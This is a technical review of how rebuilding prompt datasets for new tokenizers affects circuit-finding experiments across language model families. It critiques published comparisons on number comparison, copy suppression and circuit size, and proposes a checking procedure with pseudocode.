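Moving a dataset to a new tokenizer can change the names, the templates that survive filtering, the range of years and where the prompt ends. Some of these changes resemble ones that altered the circuit within a single model. If the experiment then finds a different circuit in the target model, the result doesn't show whether the model or the new prompts caused the difference.

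Within the source model, researchers can use the Jaccard index to compare the circuit found on the original prompts with the one found on the rebuilt prompts. If these differ much more than circuits found on two draws of the original dataset, the rebuilding has changed the experiment before the target model is involved. Testing each circuit on the other's prompts then shows whether the change affects the output. Researchers can't use the index to compare circuits across the two models, because head 9.6 in GPT-2 has no matching head in Llama. They have to compare the roles of the heads, the size of the circuits or their faithfulness instead.

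Filtering can also change the balance of a mixed dataset. Rai and colleagues mixed indirect object prompts with a sequence-completion task in varying shares and searched for one circuit in GPT-2 small for each mixture. With no indirect object prompts, the circuit scored below zero on the indirect object task. At 30%, it reached 88% of the faithfulness of a circuit found on indirect object prompts alone, and at 40% it was equally faithful. If templates behave like these two tasks, a filter that shifts ABBA and BABA from 50% each to 60% and 40% should do little harm. A filter that removes nearly all BABA prompts could produce a circuit that no longer covers them, as in GPT-2, where the ABBA circuit scored 0.52 on BABA prompts.

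## Can published differences between model families come from the dataset?

Three comparisons published since 2024 report that models from different families do the same task in different ways. In each one, the tokens, prompts or corruption also differ between the two sides, so the dataset could explain some of the result.

### Number comparison in Qwen, Llama and Gemma

Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, asked six models questions like "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:". They used only models that gave the correct answer, "Yes" or "No", a higher logit than the wrong one on at least 98% of 1,000 random questions. In every clean prompt the first number is larger, so the answer is "Yes". The corrupted prompt swaps the two numbers, which makes the answer "No".

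They then copied clean activations into the corrupted run. In the four Qwen models, they found one or two attention heads that seem to write the result of the comparison at the end of the prompt. In Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, they found no heads that stood out sharply and concluded that these models spread the computation over many components.

The table shows the normalised effects of the three strongest heads in each model.

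| Model | First head | Second head | Third head | First / second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.317 | 0.277 | 0.167 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.371 | 0.204 | 0.073 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.332 | 0.168 | 0.161 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.217 | 0.126 | 0.118 | 1.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.232 | 0.090 | 0.065 | 2.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.083 | 0.070 | 0.068 | 1.2 |

These scores don't support the conclusion for Llama. Its strongest head stands out from its second-strongest more than in any of the Qwen models. That head also has a slightly larger effect than the strongest head of Qwen2.5-7B, the Qwen model closest to Llama in size. Only Gemma has both low scores and a flat ranking.

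Bhardia and colleagues have better evidence from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which activations vary most. They plotted the residual streams of clean and corrupted prompts along the first two directions. In the Qwen models, the two groups overlap before the layer with the strongest head and separate after it. In Llama they separate by layer 13, two layers before the strongest head, and in Gemma they begin to separate around layer 18, seven layers before it. The strongest heads in Llama and Gemma therefore seem to pass on a signal that already exists. But a plot of two directions can miss a signal that lies along others, so the overlap in Qwen doesn't prove that the signal is absent before the strongest head.

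#### What the first token contains

Patching the first token of either number changed the output in all six models, which Bhardia and colleagues describe as a shared sensitivity to the most significant digit. But they patched positions 3 and 9 in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma, and positions 3 and 7 in Llama. These positions match the tokenizers' usual splits. The first token of 1923 is 1 in Qwen and Gemma, but 192 in Llama.

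Swapping the numbers makes this harder to interpret. Suppose the clean prompt asks "Is 7912 > 4358?" and the corrupted prompt asks "Is 4358 > 7912?". Patching the first number's first token before the first layer is the same as changing the text:

| Run | Qwen and Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | 4358 > 7912 (No) | 4358 > 7912 (No) |
| First token patched | 7358 > 7912 (No) | 7918 > 7912 (Yes) |

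The patched token always equals the first token of the other number, so the remaining digits decide the answer. If the numbers are uniform between 1000 and 9999, the right answer after the patch is "Yes" for about 44% of pairs in Qwen and Gemma and 45% in Llama. The average effects could therefore look alike even though the patch restores one digit in Qwen and Gemma and three in Llama. Because Llama's three digits are restored together, its result doesn't show that the leading digit matters more than the next two.

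The split can't explain the contrast between families, though, because Gemma splits the numbers exactly as Qwen does and yet differs most from Qwen. Model size or instruction tuning could still explain it, since Llama and Gemma are the two largest models in the study and the only ones labeled as instruction-tuned.

#### Every clean answer is "Yes"

In each of these pairs, three things change together: whether the first number is larger, whether the stated inequality is true, and which word the model should produce. A head that only promotes the word "Yes" could therefore get the same patching score as one that compares the numbers. Bhardia and colleagues also pushed the output of the Qwen heads along its main direction, which shifted the balance between "Yes" and "No", but either kind of head would produce that shift.

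Using "No" prompts as the clean prompts wouldn't separate the three variables, because all three would reverse together. Adding questions with "<" would help, since the answer would then sometimes be "Yes" when the first number is smaller.

The PCA plots are also hard to interpret because the first number's size alone partly predicts the group. The first number is the larger of two random numbers in every clean prompt and the smaller in every corrupted one. With uniform numbers, checking whether it is above the midpoint would sort 75% of the prompts correctly. The partial separation in Gemma could therefore come from the first number's size rather than a comparison of the two numbers. All six models received the same pairs, so this flaw alone doesn't create a difference between families, but the plots may show different variables in different models.

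#### Another prompt for the same Qwen model

Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, studied number comparison in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B and found the comparison in a different place. Their prompts give one solved example and then end with text like "The maximum of 60 and 10 is". The corrupted prompt changes only one number, for instance from 60 to 3, which makes the other number the maximum. They used every set of numbers in both orders, so the larger number comes first in half of the clean prompts.

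They found that head 14 of layer 14 copies information about the first number to the position of the second. The MLPs of layers 14 and 15 compare the two numbers there, and a single direction in the residual stream after layer 15 holds the result. Bhardia and colleagues instead identified head 15 of layer 18, at the last token of the prompt. They patched individual heads only at that position, so their search could not have found a head that acts at the second number.

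The two results may describe successive steps. In prompts with three numbers, Hindupur and colleagues found that information about the answer reaches the last token mainly at layer 20. Bhardia and colleagues' four strongest heads in Qwen2.5-7B are in layers 18 and 20. If the model also completes the comparison at the second number on yes/no questions, the layer-18 head only moves the result to the last token. Much of the contrast between families would then disappear, because Bhardia and colleagues assign the same role to the strongest heads in Llama and Gemma.

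Nobody has shown this for the yes/no prompts, and the two studies also differ in the length of the numbers, the required answer and the model version. The best-supported difference between families is therefore only that the two groups of prompts become separable earlier, relative to the strongest head, in Llama and Gemma than in Qwen.

### Copy suppression in Pythia and GPT-2

In the indirect object task, the two negative name mover heads in GPT-2 small lower the score of the right name. Later work calls this behaviour copy suppression. A head that does this attends to an earlier word that the model is already likely to predict, and lowers that word's probability.

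Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found copy suppression heads in Pythia too, but there the heads help with the task. Their explanation is that both names are already likely by the time these heads act, so the heads lower the probability of the name that occurs most often, which is the wrong one. The rest of the circuit uses largely the same types of head as in GPT-2 small, although Pythia-160M's circuit has no duplicate token heads.

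The experiment used 70 prompts from Wang and colleagues' generator. Its corrupted prompts replace S2 with IO, whereas Wang and colleagues used sentences with three new names. A simple calculation suggests that this difference doesn't explain why the heads help in one model family and hurt in the other.

Suppose a head lowers one name's logit by 1. The table gives the head's effect on the logit difference between the original IO and S. A head's measured contribution is this effect on the clean prompt minus its effect on the corrupted one.

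| Head lowers | Clean prompt | Three new names | S2 replaced with IO | Measured with new names | Measured with IO at S2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The name the model favours (as in GPT-2) | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| The repeated name (as in Pythia) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 2 |

Replacing S2 with IO doubles the measured contribution but doesn't change its sign. The sign would change only if a head treated the two name positions differently, and averaging over both name orders would largely remove that effect. When Zhang and Nanda put IO at S2 in GPT-2 small, the negative name mover 11.10 still reduced the logit difference.

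The rule for selecting heads is a more serious concern. When Tigges and colleagues tracked the circuit during training, they kept a head only if removing it lowered the logit difference. That rule would exclude any copy suppression head that hurts performance. But their appendix has a category for heads that hurt, so they may not have applied the rule at every stage. Listing every copy suppression head in both families, with the sign of its effect, before selecting any of them could settle the question.

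The names may also need checking, because the generator's names are all one token in GPT-2 but Pythia's tokenizer may split some of them.

#### Later use of the comparison

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, treat the difference between GPT-2 and Pythia as established. They use it to test a method for judging whether two models share an algorithm without first identifying the algorithm.

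The method makes altered copies of each model by replacing the outputs of heads that don't matter to the task. It then checks whether a model's internal representations are closer to those of its own altered copy than to those of the other model. Each of n rounds has two such checks, one for each model. If the model's own copy is closer in s of the 2n checks, then

congruity = 1 − |s / n − 1|

A congruity of 1 means the checks don't distinguish the other model from an altered copy. If the model's own copy is closer every time, the score is 0.

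The average score between GPT-2 and Pythia models was 0.13 on 200 indirect object sentences, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. Sun and Toneva interpret this as agreeing with the earlier circuit studies.

The result shows that the families' representations differ on the same sentences, but not why. Models in a family share a tokenizer and have similar training data, and either could make their representations more alike even if models outside the family use the same algorithm. It is also hard to explain why Pythia-160M is unusually close to GPT-2 medium, and Pythia-410M to GPT-2 small.

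The method also does not provide a matched search for the circuits. Sun and Toneva took the lists of unimportant heads from the earlier studies, which had used different prompts and methods. The altered copies use another corruption, which swaps the two names wherever they occur. This changes which name repeats but not where it repeats, so the output of a head that carries only the position signal would hardly change.

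A matched experiment would use the same names, templates, corruption and selection rule to search for circuits in GPT-2 and Pythia. Neither Tigges and colleagues nor Sun and Toneva did this. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* comes closer, although it doesn't include Pythia. It uses the same templates for three GPT-2 models, Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5, and in each model it isolates a small set of directions at END that controls the answer.

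The paper first removed what the task variables and the template could explain, then compared these directions between models. The three strongest correlations averaged 0.65, 0.58 and 0.52 over the 15 pairs of models, against 0.29, 0.25 and 0.23 with shuffled prompts. Three of the pairs contain only GPT-2 models, and the other 12 cross families. Much of the structure at END therefore seems to be common to these families when the templates match. This doesn't contradict the result for Pythia, since two models could represent the answer similarly at END and still use copy suppression heads differently to compute it.

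### Circuit size in Pythia and Qwen2.5

Venkatesh compared three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models and found that Qwen2.5 concentrates each task in far fewer heads. He proposes that the difference comes from the attention architecture. Each Pythia head has its own queries, keys and values, while Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which each head has its own queries but groups of heads share keys and values.

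For the indirect object task, Venkatesh removed heads in order of importance until the logit difference had fallen by 80%.

| Model | Logit difference | Drop from removing the top head | Heads for an 80% drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.290 | 0.108 | 5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.408 | 0.231 | 2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.546 | 0.250 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.389 | 0.772 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.368 | 1.860 | 1 |
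| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.791 | 0.948 | 1 |

Besides the separately filtered names, the factual recall prompts differ between the families in the number of facts and the wording. The Pythia prompts used 84 shared facts, written as sentences to complete, and the Qwen2.5 prompts used 230, written as questions. The wording alone could change the circuit, since Rai and colleagues found circuits that failed when the task was reworded for the same model.

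The factual results are therefore the hardest to attribute to architecture. Comparing the two families on common facts would require the same wording for both, and could use at most the 84 facts that all the Pythia models recall. The choice of facts is probably a smaller problem than the wording, because Qwen2.5's top heads were the same on its two sets of facts, but the effect of the wording hasn't been tested. The results are also inconsistent for Qwen2.5-0.5B, which needs one removal according to the results table but eight according to part of the text.

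The other two tasks are better evidence against a dataset explanation. Both families received the same kind of indirect object sentence. The induction task, which tests copying from random sequences with a repeated token, has no names to filter and no question format. The two larger Pythia models still needed 22 and 28 removals, compared with 2 to 6 for the Qwen2.5 models. Pythia-160M couldn't do the task.

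Weak task scores don't explain the contrast either. All six logit differences are low compared with the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured in GPT-2 small. But Pythia's logit difference is lower than Qwen2.5's at every size. That should make an 80% drop easier to reach, yet Pythia still needed more heads.

The low scores make the individual measurements less certain. Removing the top head of Qwen2.5-0.5B lowered the logit difference by 0.772 in the ranking of heads but by 0.535 in a separate check. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the drop was 1.860 in the ranking and 2.398 in the check. One likely reason is that Venkatesh ranked the heads on only 20 sentences.

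#### What counts as one head

The unit of counting may matter more than the prompts. In these Qwen2.5 models, six or seven heads share each set of values. If each removal sets the shared values to zero, it disables all of those heads, while a removal in Pythia disables only one. The count for the indirect object task would then be at least six heads in Qwen2.5 against two to five in Pythia, which reverses the result. Venkatesh attributes the concentration to the shared values, but a comparison that removes equal numbers of query heads would show how much of the concentration remains.

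The zero baseline also leaves it unclear whether the most important heads are task-specific. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B, the most important head is in layer 0 for both the indirect object task and factual recall. A head that early may supply something the model needs for almost any text. As a control, Venkatesh removed a random head from a middle layer, which did no damage, so the task doesn't break whenever a head is removed. But this control doesn't show that the layer-0 head belongs to a task-specific circuit. Showing that would require removing the same head and testing an unrelated task.

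Venkatesh acknowledges that the families also differ in tokenizer, training data and training method, and that only matched models trained with and without grouped-query attention could isolate its effect. The dataset could plausibly explain the factual results, but it can't explain the whole pattern.

### Differences that remain when the prompts match

Models can differ even when the dataset stays the same. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the indirect object task on GPT-2 small and five models with the same architecture, using names that are single tokens in GPT-2. The five share a training method and differ from one another only in their random starting weights.

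For each model, He and colleagues took the 14 most influential attention heads and tested all 16,384 subsets on 2,048 pairs of prompts. They replaced each subset's outputs with those from another prompt and recorded how often the answer changed to match that prompt. The smallest subset that succeeded often enough had three heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of the other models. A search over all 144 heads in GPT-2 small found no single head or pair that was sufficient. All six models had accuracies between 98.9% and 99.8%.

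The tokenizer and the prompts can't explain this difference. However, the size of the circuit depends on the success rate we count as sufficient. With a threshold of 95%, the five models no longer all need the same number of heads, and some need three. In one model, the number rose from two to three and fell back to two in the second half of training. A difference of one head can therefore come from a success rate moving slightly across the threshold rather than from the models using different algorithms.

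These results set a baseline for comparisons between families. If models that differ only in their starting weights can need different numbers of heads, the same difference between Pythia and Qwen2.5 does not have to come from the architecture or the dataset.

### How a dataset can create a false match

A false match makes two models look more alike than they are. None of the studies above documents one between model families, but there are at least three ways it could happen.

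Filtering can remove the prompts on which the models differ. Suppose the source model identifies which name is repeated, while the target model always answers with the first name. The target is right on "Mary and John … John" but wrong on "John and Mary … John", so a filter that keeps only correct answers would remove every prompt of the second kind. On the remaining prompts, both models answer "Mary" and both have heads that copy the first name to the output. This could happen, but there is no documented case. Comparing the balance of templates before and after filtering would help detect it.

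Summing over positions can hide where a component acts. According to Hindupur and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B compares the numbers at the position of the second number. Another model might copy both numbers to END and compare them there. If both models used attention heads followed by MLPs in the middle layers, their circuits would look much the same without positions. Haklay and colleagues showed that summing changes which edges rank highest within a model, but they didn't test whether it makes different models appear to match.

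Some prompts are also so easy that researchers can't use them to distinguish between mechanisms. Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, using sequences of tokens drawn at random from each model's own vocabulary, which avoids split words. In a repeated sequence such as "a b c a b c", the same token always follows "c", so a model can solve the task by copying the token that followed "c" earlier.

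They also built sequences from blocks such as "b c a" and "c b a", in which "c" is followed sometimes by "a" and sometimes by "b". The model has to use the earlier tokens to work out which block it is in. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, some later induction heads learned to attend to the right continuation, while an early one attended to both about equally.

Both kinds of head would succeed on the simple sequence, so a model with only the simple kind would appear to match one that has both. Only the harder sequences would distinguish them. Saanum and colleagues report similar results on the harder sequences for Gemma-2, Llama-3.2, SmolLM3 and Qwen3.

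### How a dataset can create a false mismatch

Llama-3-8B scored 0% on the original greater-than prompts because its tokenizer splits years in an unusual way. This is the clearest example of a false mismatch between models, since the score could have been mistaken for an inability to compare years.

A corruption can also trace a different variable from the one in the original study. Zhang and Nanda found one set of heads in GPT-2 small when they corrupted S2 and a different set when they corrupted the earlier names. This is the best-documented case because the model stayed the same. The two studies of Qwen2.5-7B may be another case. One swapped both numbers and the other changed only one, and they identified different heads, but they also used different prompts and searched different positions.

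How an experiment combines patches can have a similar effect. Hindupur and colleagues note that patching a single head had almost no effect while the rest of the residual stream at that position was still corrupted, so they restored part of the stream along with each head. A replication that patched each head alone might miss a head they found, even in the same model.

Finally, a weak task score can distort any result expressed as a percentage. Suppose removing one head lowers the logit difference by 0.3 in both Pythia-160M and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Using Venkatesh's scores, the same 0.3 drop is 103% of Pythia's logit difference but 22% of Qwen's. By the 80% criterion, Pythia's circuit would consist of one head, while Qwen's would need several. Venkatesh's own contrast runs in the opposite direction, so this distortion remains possible but undocumented between model families.

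## How should a dataset be rebuilt and checked before patching?

Before patching, a researcher can catch many false matches and mismatches by checking the new prompts against the target model's tokenizer and then running them on the source model, where the circuit is already known.

### The steps in order

1. Write down which variable the original pair changed and what it kept fixed. In the greater-than pair, the last two digits of the start year change and the century doesn't. Anyone who later has to replace "01" needs this note to judge which substitutes keep the experiment the same.
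2. Tokenize every name or number inside its finished sentence, because the space before a word and the text around it can change the split.
3. Choose the pool of names or numbers. A common pool is preferable here, since the source and target can then run exactly the same text.
4. Rebuild the pairs. This has to follow the choice of pool, because each corrupted prompt needs a replacement that splits like the original.
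5. Check the number of tokens, where their boundaries fall and which role each one plays. A pair can pass one of these checks and fail another.
6. Measure the task score on the clean and corrupted prompts. Patching results mean little if the two scores are almost the same. TransformerLens also recommends testing early on that the model can do the task, and has a function for this, `test_prompt`.
7. Only then patch.

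The first step also determines how varied the prompts should be. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes and similar prompts when searching for components, but varied prompts when confirming a circuit, so that every variable in the proposed mechanism changes. A tokenizer filter that leaves a narrow set of names may therefore be enough for the search but not for confirming the circuit.

A quick measure can show in advance how much trouble numbers will cause. *TokEval* (Meister, 2026), a set of tests for tokenizers, groups numbers by length, records how each one splits and computes the entropy of the patterns. A digit-level tokenizer scores 0 on four-digit numbers because it splits them all the same way. A tokenizer that keeps half of them whole and cuts the other half in the middle scores 1 bit. A score of 0 doesn't guarantee that the original prompts will work after a port. Llama 3's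 tokenizer splits all four-digit years the same way, but in the wrong place for the original greater-than prompts.

### Checking the tokens

The following pseudocode covers step 5. A role is a stretch of text with one function, such as IO, S2 or the last two digits of the start year.

```
for each pair (clean, corrupted):
    for each prompt in the pair:
        tokens = tokenize(prompt)      # same start-of-text setting as the run
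        require: tokenize(prompt + answer) begins with tokens
        for each role:
            positions[role] = tokens that overlap the role's characters
            require: none of these tokens overlaps another role
    require: both prompts have the same number of tokens
    require: every role has the same positions in both prompts
    require: tokens differ only in the roles meant to change
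    if a check fails: save the reason and drop the pair
```

The first requirement involves comparing the prompt with a finished sentence, which would have revealed the problem with the original greater-than prompts in Llama 3. The second catches tokens that mix two roles, such as 173, which combines the century with the decade. The last catches accidental changes, such as a replacement name that appears twice.

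Saving the reason for each failure shows whether the filter removes some templates more than others. A schema or mapping that handles prompts of different lengths replaces the two requirements about length and position.

It is also useful to compare how the two tokenizers split the same text. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) aligns models with different tokenizers by keeping only the token boundaries they share and pooling the activations between those boundaries. For 1732, GPT-2 and a digit-level model share the boundary between 17 and 32, so a researcher can compare the models on each half of the year separately. GPT-2 and Llama 3 share no boundary inside the year, so they can be compared only on the whole year.

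Another test is to patch a prompt with its own activations, which takes one line of code. If the output changes, the patching code has an error that no check on the tokens would find.

### Running the new prompts on the source model

The main control is to repeat the search on the source model with the rebuilt dataset. If the known GPT-2 circuit no longer appears there, the new dataset has changed the experiment, and failing to find the circuit in the target model is weak evidence about that model.

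With the original prompts included, there are four experiments:

| | Original prompts | Rebuilt prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | Reproduces the published result | Tests the rebuilding |
| Target model | Tests the model on the same data | The port |

The published result has to be reproduced first. If the researcher's own code doesn't find the circuit in the source model with the original prompts, the other three experiments have no baseline. The next table assumes the code does find it, and gives the most likely interpretation of each combination of results from the other three experiments.

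| Source, rebuilt | Target, original | Target, rebuilt | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | Found | Found | The circuit replicates |
| Found | Missing | Missing | The models differ, provided the target does the task |
| Found | Missing | Found | The original prompts don't suit the target |
| Found | Found | Missing | The rebuilding went wrong only for the target, perhaps through a position error |
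| Missing | Found | Found | The circuit replicates on the original prompts, but the new ones affect the source differently |
| Missing | Found | Missing | The rebuilding changed the experiment for both models |
| Missing | Missing | Missing | The models may differ on the original prompts, and the new ones can't test this |
| Missing | Missing | Found | The models don't match on either dataset |

Before it starts, the experiment needs a definition of what counts as finding the circuit, such as heads with the same role ranking among the ten strongest. It also needs several draws of each dataset, because circuits found using two halves of the same data can differ considerably.

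Comparing scores gives more detail than recording only whether the circuit was found. Suppose, as an invented example, that the circuit's faithfulness is 0.85 in the source model with the original prompts and 0.55 in the target model with the rebuilt ones. If the source model scores 0.60 on the rebuilt prompts, then 0.25 of the 0.30 gap appears without changing the model, and the two models differ by only 0.05 on the same data.

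#### When the original prompts can't run on the target

When a port needs new prompts, the target model often can't do the task on the old ones, as with Llama 3 on the greater-than task. The source and target can then be compared only on the rebuilt prompts. This comparison still works if the source model shows the known circuit on those prompts, but it can't show whether the rebuilding affected the target differently from the source. Forcing the old token split so that the target can run on the old prompts is risky.

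The comparison is harder when the rebuilt prompts don't suit the source model either. For example, the Llama 3 prompt ending in "173" doesn't suit GPT-2, which processes the year as "17" followed by two more digits. An intermediate dataset of prompts that stop at "to the year" can help, because these suit both tokenizers. The researcher can first test in GPT-2 whether removing the final "17" changes the circuit, then run the same prompts on Llama 3. The researcher must then test separately, within Llama 3, the change from those prompts to the ones ending in "173". If no such chain of small changes exists, the result describes how the target model does a similar task and doesn't count as a successful or failed replication.

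### A port of greater-than to a digit-level model

Suppose the source model is GPT-2 small and the target model's tokenizer splits every number into single digits. The target's tokenizer accepts the original prompts, so all four experiments are possible. The scores in this example are invented.

The variable is the last two digits of the start year, with the century fixed. In the target model, each of these digits is its own token, so the roles are the century (two tokens), the tens digit, the units digit and END, which is the last digit of the final "17". The code should look up these roles by their characters, not by fixed position.

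GPT-2's tokenizer limits the pool of start years, since the target's tokenizer splits every year the same way. The port keeps the 80 of the original 97 endings that differ from "01" in both digits, so each clean and corrupted pair differs in the same two tokens in the target. Across seven centuries, this gives 560 start years, minus any that GPT-2 doesn't split in the middle.

The original corruption, for instance 1738 to 1701, changes the tens and units digits together, so it does not show which digit a component carries in the target model. A second set of pairs should therefore change only the units digit, for instance 1738 to 1730. Nine of the 80 endings already end in 0, which leaves 71 for this set. Lowering the units digit works better than raising it because, after 1739, the model should still avoid every ending that was invalid after 1738, and the score would hardly fall.

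The metric is the two-step probability difference. For 1738, a tens digit of 3 is valid only if a 9 follows, so the second-step score is the probability of a 9 after the 3 minus the probability of a digit from 0 to 8.

| Start year | P(0 to 2) | P(3) | P(4 to 9) | Second-step score | Probability difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1738 (clean) | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| 1701 (both digits changed) | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.80 | −0.63 |
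| 1730 (units digit changed) | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.80 | 0.04 |
| 1730, with one head patched | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.70 | 0.34 |

The clean prompt scores 0.80 − 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.79. The model does the task, and both corruptions lower the score enough for patching. The probability of a tens digit of 3 rises from 0.10 to 0.45 when the units digit changes from 8 to 0, so this model uses the units digit when it predicts the tens digit.

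The same pairs now go through GPT-2. The 1701 pairs are a subset of the original data, so they test only whether dropping 17 endings matters. The known circuit should appear. The 1730 pairs use a new corruption. In GPT-2, they change the same token as the 1701 pairs, but from 38 to 30 instead of from 38 to 01, so the same components should respond, though probably less strongly. If those components don't respond, only the 1701 pairs support a comparison with the published circuit.

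Patching can then start in the target model. The last row of the table shows the result of copying one head's clean output at END into the run with 1730. The normalised score is (0.34 − 0.04) / (0.79 − 0.04) = 0.40. Most of the improvement comes from the first step, where the model moves probability from 3 to higher tens digits. If the head attends to the units digit, it does part of what the attention heads do in GPT-2. Another head might carry the tens digit, and only the 1701 pairs could reveal it.

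*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), a study of how models apply rules from examples, uses two controls that would fit here. The first patches the same heads from a prompt with the same rule but unrelated tokens, which for greater-than could be a clean prompt with a different start year. If this patch restores the score just as well, the heads aren't carrying the value 38. The second control patches an equal number of random heads from outside the circuit. The study also patches each query head's output separately, so heads that share keys and values are still counted individually and the total is easier to compare with GPT-2's.

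If the target model has heads that carry both digits to END and later MLPs that favour larger endings, the ported experiment would support the claim that the two models use a similar mechanism. It wouldn't show that the models represent years in the same way, since GPT-2 receives 38 as one token and the target model has to combine two.

### Models that differ only in their tokenizer

The two-by-two design separates the effect of the prompts from the effect of the model, but GPT-2 small and a modern digit-level model differ in size, architecture and training data as well as in tokenizer. Comparing models trained the same way but with different tokenizers would remove most of these other differences.

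In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) trained 14 models that differ in little besides the tokenizer. All use the Llama-3.2-1B architecture, with about a billion parameters outside the embeddings, and each was trained on about 100 billion tokens of text in five languages, 40 billion of them English. The models start from the same weights, and tokens shared between vocabularies start with the same embeddings. The tokenizers include those of GPT-2; Llama 3.2, which groups digits in threes; and Qwen 3 and Gemma 2, which split numbers into single digits. One could therefore repeat the greater-than port between two of these models.

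Altıntaş and colleagues measured how much accuracy models lose when questions are altered in ways that affect tokenization. They wrote 40 simple questions, had native speakers translate them into four other languages, and introduced typos, unusual characters and other such changes. With additional sets of mathematics and science questions, the test had about 5,000 items. The average relative loss of accuracy ranged from 17% with TokenMonster, an unconventional tokenizer, to 27% with Mistral's Tekken. Model size made little difference, as models with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and the same tokenizer lost 26%, 26% and 22%.

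The models differ in more than their tokenizers. All were trained on the same number of tokens, so those with longer tokens were trained on more text, from about 100 GB for the model that reads single bytes to 471 GB for the one with Gemma 2's tokenizer. Training four models on equal amounts of text gave similar results for robustness, though not for accuracy on the unaltered questions. The tokenizers also differ in several ways at once, including vocabulary size and how they handle spaces.

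Meister's models complement these because they hold the text constant instead of the number of tokens. Meister trained and released 1.27-billion-parameter models with 46 tokenizer configurations. The 44 custom tokenizers have vocabularies of about 128,000 tokens. Some group digits in threes from the left, and others from the right. Five never join digits, but they were also trained with a different algorithm, so comparing them with the others doesn't isolate the effect of digit grouping.

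There appear to be no published circuit experiments on either set of models. The models would first need to be able to do the task. In *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026), the TokSuite models with the GPT-2, Llama and Qwen tokenizers score 0.767, 0.798 and 0.813 on an English analogy test where chance is 0.25. These scores are similar, but the test doesn't involve years or indirect objects. Altıntaş and colleagues left harder mathematics out of their benchmark because models of this size performed inconsistently.

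A general measure of model quality can't replace the task score. Researchers often compare models with different tokenizers by bits per byte, the number of bits a model needs to encode a text divided by the text's length in bytes. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows that even this measure depends on the tokenizer. Models that give every token the same probability have learned nothing and should tie, but on English text the one with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens scored best. Among Meister's trained models, bits per byte explained less than a tenth of the variation in any of four benchmark scores.

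Schaeffer and Koyejo also split a model's loss on the right answer to a multiple-choice question into two parts, one for giving any of the listed answers and one for choosing the right answer among them. Across 49 models from TokSuite and TokEval, changing the tokenizer mostly affected the first part. If names behave similarly, a new tokenizer could change how readily a model writes a name after "gave a drink to" without changing which name it prefers. The logit difference would then be a better measure than probability for comparing models with different tokenizers.

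#### Evidence from arithmetic

The closest experiment to a circuit comparison separately varies how the question and the answer are split into tokens. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) trained small four-layer models to add three-digit numbers, written with the units digit first, and kept the architecture and training data the same throughout. For each condition, the table shows the accuracy of the five best training runs and which digits of the sum linear probes could recover just before the answer.

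| Numbers in the question | Answer | Accuracy | Recoverable digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single digits | Single digits | 1.000 | First only |
| One token each | Single digits | 0.986 | First only |
| Single digits | One token | 0.989 | All three |
| One token each | One token | 0.853 | All three |

What the models had computed by this point depended more on how the answer was split into tokens than on how the question was split, which suggests matching the answer's split first when porting a dataset. The question's split still has some effect. The two models with one-token answers differ by 14 percentage points in accuracy. When Baeumel and colleagues wrote the numbers in the usual order, so that carries affect digits the model has already written, probes recovered the answer's second digit with an accuracy of 0.29 when the question was split into single digits and 0.69 when its numbers were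 kept whole.

Two other studies are consistent with the idea that how the answer is split into tokens matters. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on addition. Models whose answers took several tokens developed periodic representations of numbers, while the representations in models with one-token answers varied with the training method. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) studied circuits in existing models and proposes that models with multi-digit tokens process each digit of the answer along its own path, whereas single-digit models have one main circuit for the next digit and a smaller one that may handle carries. Those models also differ in training data and architecture, a problem TokSuite could solve.

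### What the tools check

No common tool does the whole procedure, mainly because software can't know what role a word is meant to have.

| Tool | What it provides | What it leaves to the user |
|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Tokens as text, position lookup, a test of the task | Roles, choice of partner, meaning of each position |
| MIB's data | Fixed prompts and counterfactuals, names checked on its own models | Checks for any other model |
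| circuit-tracer | A circuit from a single prompt | Comparison across prompts, positions for interventions |

By default, TransformerLens masks padding only at the start or end of a prompt, according to its notes on tokenization functions. If someone inserts a padding token after "Mary" to match the length of a two-token name, the model will attend to it as ordinary text.

The second default changed in TransformerLens version 3, which introduced a new way of loading models. The old loader centred a model's weights and merged some of the normalisation into them. The new one keeps the original weights unless the user turns on a compatibility mode. The old loader's changes should leave logit differences the same, but they alter internal activations, so replacing an activation with zeros can have a different effect. A source result from the old loader and a target result from the new one therefore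 aren't fully comparable.

Someone who adds a model to MIB has to repeat the single-token check, preferably in the full templates.

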